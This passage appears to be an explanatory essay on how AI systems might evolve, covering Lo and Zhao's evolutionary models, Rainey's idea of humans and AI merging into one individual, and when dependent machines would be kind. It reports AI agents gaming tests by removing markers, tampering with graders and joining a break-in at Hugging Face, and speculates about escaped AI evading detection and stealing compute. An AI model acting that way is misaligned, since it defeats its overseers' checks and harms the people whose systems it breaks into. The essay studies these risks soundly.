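Here p is the share of wet years, f is the share of wet-year seeds, and the logarithms are natural. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, R is about 0.081, so the line typically grows about 8% less per generation than the best possible line.

Lo and Zhao supposed that the share of wet years suddenly rose from 40% to 60%, when only one individual in 10,000 already had the right mix. Under Darwinian evolution, everyone else's mix stays fixed, so the population adapts only as the descendants of the rare individuals take over. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit part of the improvement. In Lo and Zhao's example, learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals first generate variants of themselves, and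 an outside evaluator picks the best one for further learning.

The table shows the average number of generations until only a given percentage of the original loss remained.

| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

This ranking depends on how well individuals learn. In the long run, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution only if learning closes more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the original loss. In this example the threshold is 7.8%. If learning closes only 1% of the gap, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reach the 1% mark, longer than natural selection alone would take, because slow learners improve just enough to avoid being replaced by individuals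 who already have the right mix.

Agent-directed evolution does better than Lamarckian evolution largely because Lo and Zhao assumed that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best one. Real edits to a program often make it worse. The model also has no mutation, and the best mix never changes after the single change in climate.

Even under these assumptions, more search brings smaller and smaller gains. Each variant in the example can close at most half the gap, so trying 20 variants instead of 10 only reduces the time to reach 1% from 3.9 generations to about 3.7. If variants cost money, the cheapest strategy is to try fewer of them on harder problems, where each one can achieve less.

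When the evaluator is wrong, search also leads agents to the wrong answer faster. Suppose the best mix is 60%, but the evaluator rewards 50%. Agents approach 50% as quickly as they would have approached 60%, and extra variants get them there sooner. Natural selection can still correct the population, because lines with the right mix grow faster, but their advantage is only about 2% per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, they would need roughly 450 generations to make up half the population. Lo and Zhao point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine has already produced an error of this kind. One of its agents got a perfect score on a test for faked tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

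### Could people and AI become one individual?

AI might evolve together with people rather than separately. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggests that the two could become parts of one evolutionary individual, much as two simple cells once merged into a complex one. This would require each partner's reproduction to be tied to the other's.

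Rainey thinks this could start without implanting anything in people. Phones already affect people's health and choice of partner, and so probably how many children they have. If a law required every person to carry an AI device and to copy its contents onto a device for each child, families would inherit AI along with genes. Combinations of people and AI that produced more surviving children would become more common.

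An experiment with bacteria shows how a rule imposed from outside can make a partnership the unit of selection. Researchers put mixtures of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. The two kinds differed only in colour and growth rate, with green growing faster. Every two days the researchers kept half of the communities and used each one to start two new ones. When they chose communities at random, green had taken over all of them after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours survived.

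In Rainey's scenario, the AI would depend on people from the start, since people power the devices and copy their contents. People would also have to become dependent on their AI, until they could no longer live or reproduce successfully without it. Rainey expects selection on the partnership to make this happen quickly, after which the law would no longer be necessary. *Pan-Evo* describes a possible biological route, in which people lose resource-intensive brain functions that AI can perform for them. Although AI models change within months, *Pan-Evo* estimates that this change in people could take thousands of generations.

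Dependence alone wouldn't be enough. Farmers and wheat depend on each other but still reproduce separately. The greater obstacle is how easily software passes between strangers. If a company updates the same model for hundreds of millions of people overnight, there are no lasting differences between families' AI for selection to act on. Rainey notes that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, avoid conflicts partly because they come from only one parent. A similar restriction on AI would stop people from sharing its best improvements. It would also let governments or religious groups put their own aims into what children inherit, which Rainey considers a serious danger.

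### Would dependent machines be kind?

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) used a second model to work out when natural selection would produce such kindness.

Some copies in the model spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on replication. Helping is a disadvantage if all AI systems share the benefits of a thriving human population, because only the helpful copies give up resources for it. But copies of the same system can all fail together, and helping then works like insurance because people may restore the copies that helped them.

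Suppose that in a normal year each selfish copy becomes two, while each helpful copy just replaces itself. Once every ten years, a failure destroys all the selfish copies, and people restore the helpful ones. A line of only selfish copies grows 512-fold in nine years and then disappears, while a line of only helpful copies survives but never grows. If each copy has an even chance of being selfish or helpful, the line grows about 19-fold over the ten years. Growth is highest, at about 40-fold, when 80% of copies are selfish. Selection therefore favours lines in which only 20% of copies are helpful, and that may not be enough for people to survive if the selfish copies harm them.

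Even this much help depends on people rewarding the right systems and on AI needing the reward. The advantage of helping would shrink or disappear if AI learned to repair itself, and it could also shrink if there were so many AI systems that people could restore only a few. People might also stop checking which systems had helped, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

In the model, punishing selfish AI works only within limits. If penalties are too weak, selfishness is still the better strategy. If they are very strong and people can't reliably detect selfishness, pretending to help or evading the inspectors may work better than helping. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their activity on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Some 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company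 that hosts AI models. The example shows that AI systems can find ways around an imperfect grading system, though it didn't involve natural selection among generations of agents.

In Lo and Zhao's model, if AI can't restore itself, a decline in the human population also makes AI more vulnerable, which prevents AI from driving people to extinction. Butler was therefore partly right, since dependence can protect people even from machines that aren't kind. These results follow from the model's assumptions, including that selfish AI harms people and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant, and are not predictions from data on AI populations.

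### Faster evolution and innovation

Neither the model of self-designing programs nor the comparison of speeds measures innovation. In the model, when fitness has a limit, locked copies that only clone themselves eventually make up almost the entire population and use nearly all the computing power, though a few programs may go on producing new designs. In the speed comparison, adapting means adjusting a single number, and once the number is right there is nothing left to discover.

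Selection can also make things simpler, as it did with the viral RNA that lost its genes in Spiegelman's test tubes. If AI systems competed only to make copies, a version that used half the memory could run twice as many copies on the same computers. The ability to design drugs would take up memory without helping a program spread, so versions without it would have an advantage.

AI systems would evolve new abilities if those abilities helped them make more copies of themselves. In Avida, rewards for logic tasks gave programs this advantage. Competing against rivals that keep improving could also favour new abilities. For example, escaped AI might become very inventive at avoiding detection because people would keep improving their defences. A new way to steal computing power would count as an innovation if it worked and later versions built on it, even though it would be useless or harmful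 to people.

Schmidhuber describes the spread of AI into space as progress towards greater complexity, while Szathmáry fears that evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". But natural selection might not lead to the progress Schmidhuber describes, because the machines that spread might be simple ones that discover nothing and serve nobody. His "artificial scientists" use computing power to explore, and a rival could use that power to copy itself. Curiosity evolved in animals, probably because it helped them find food and avoid danger, so it might help AI systems spread too. Without people to protect it, it would last only where curious machines left more copies than the others.
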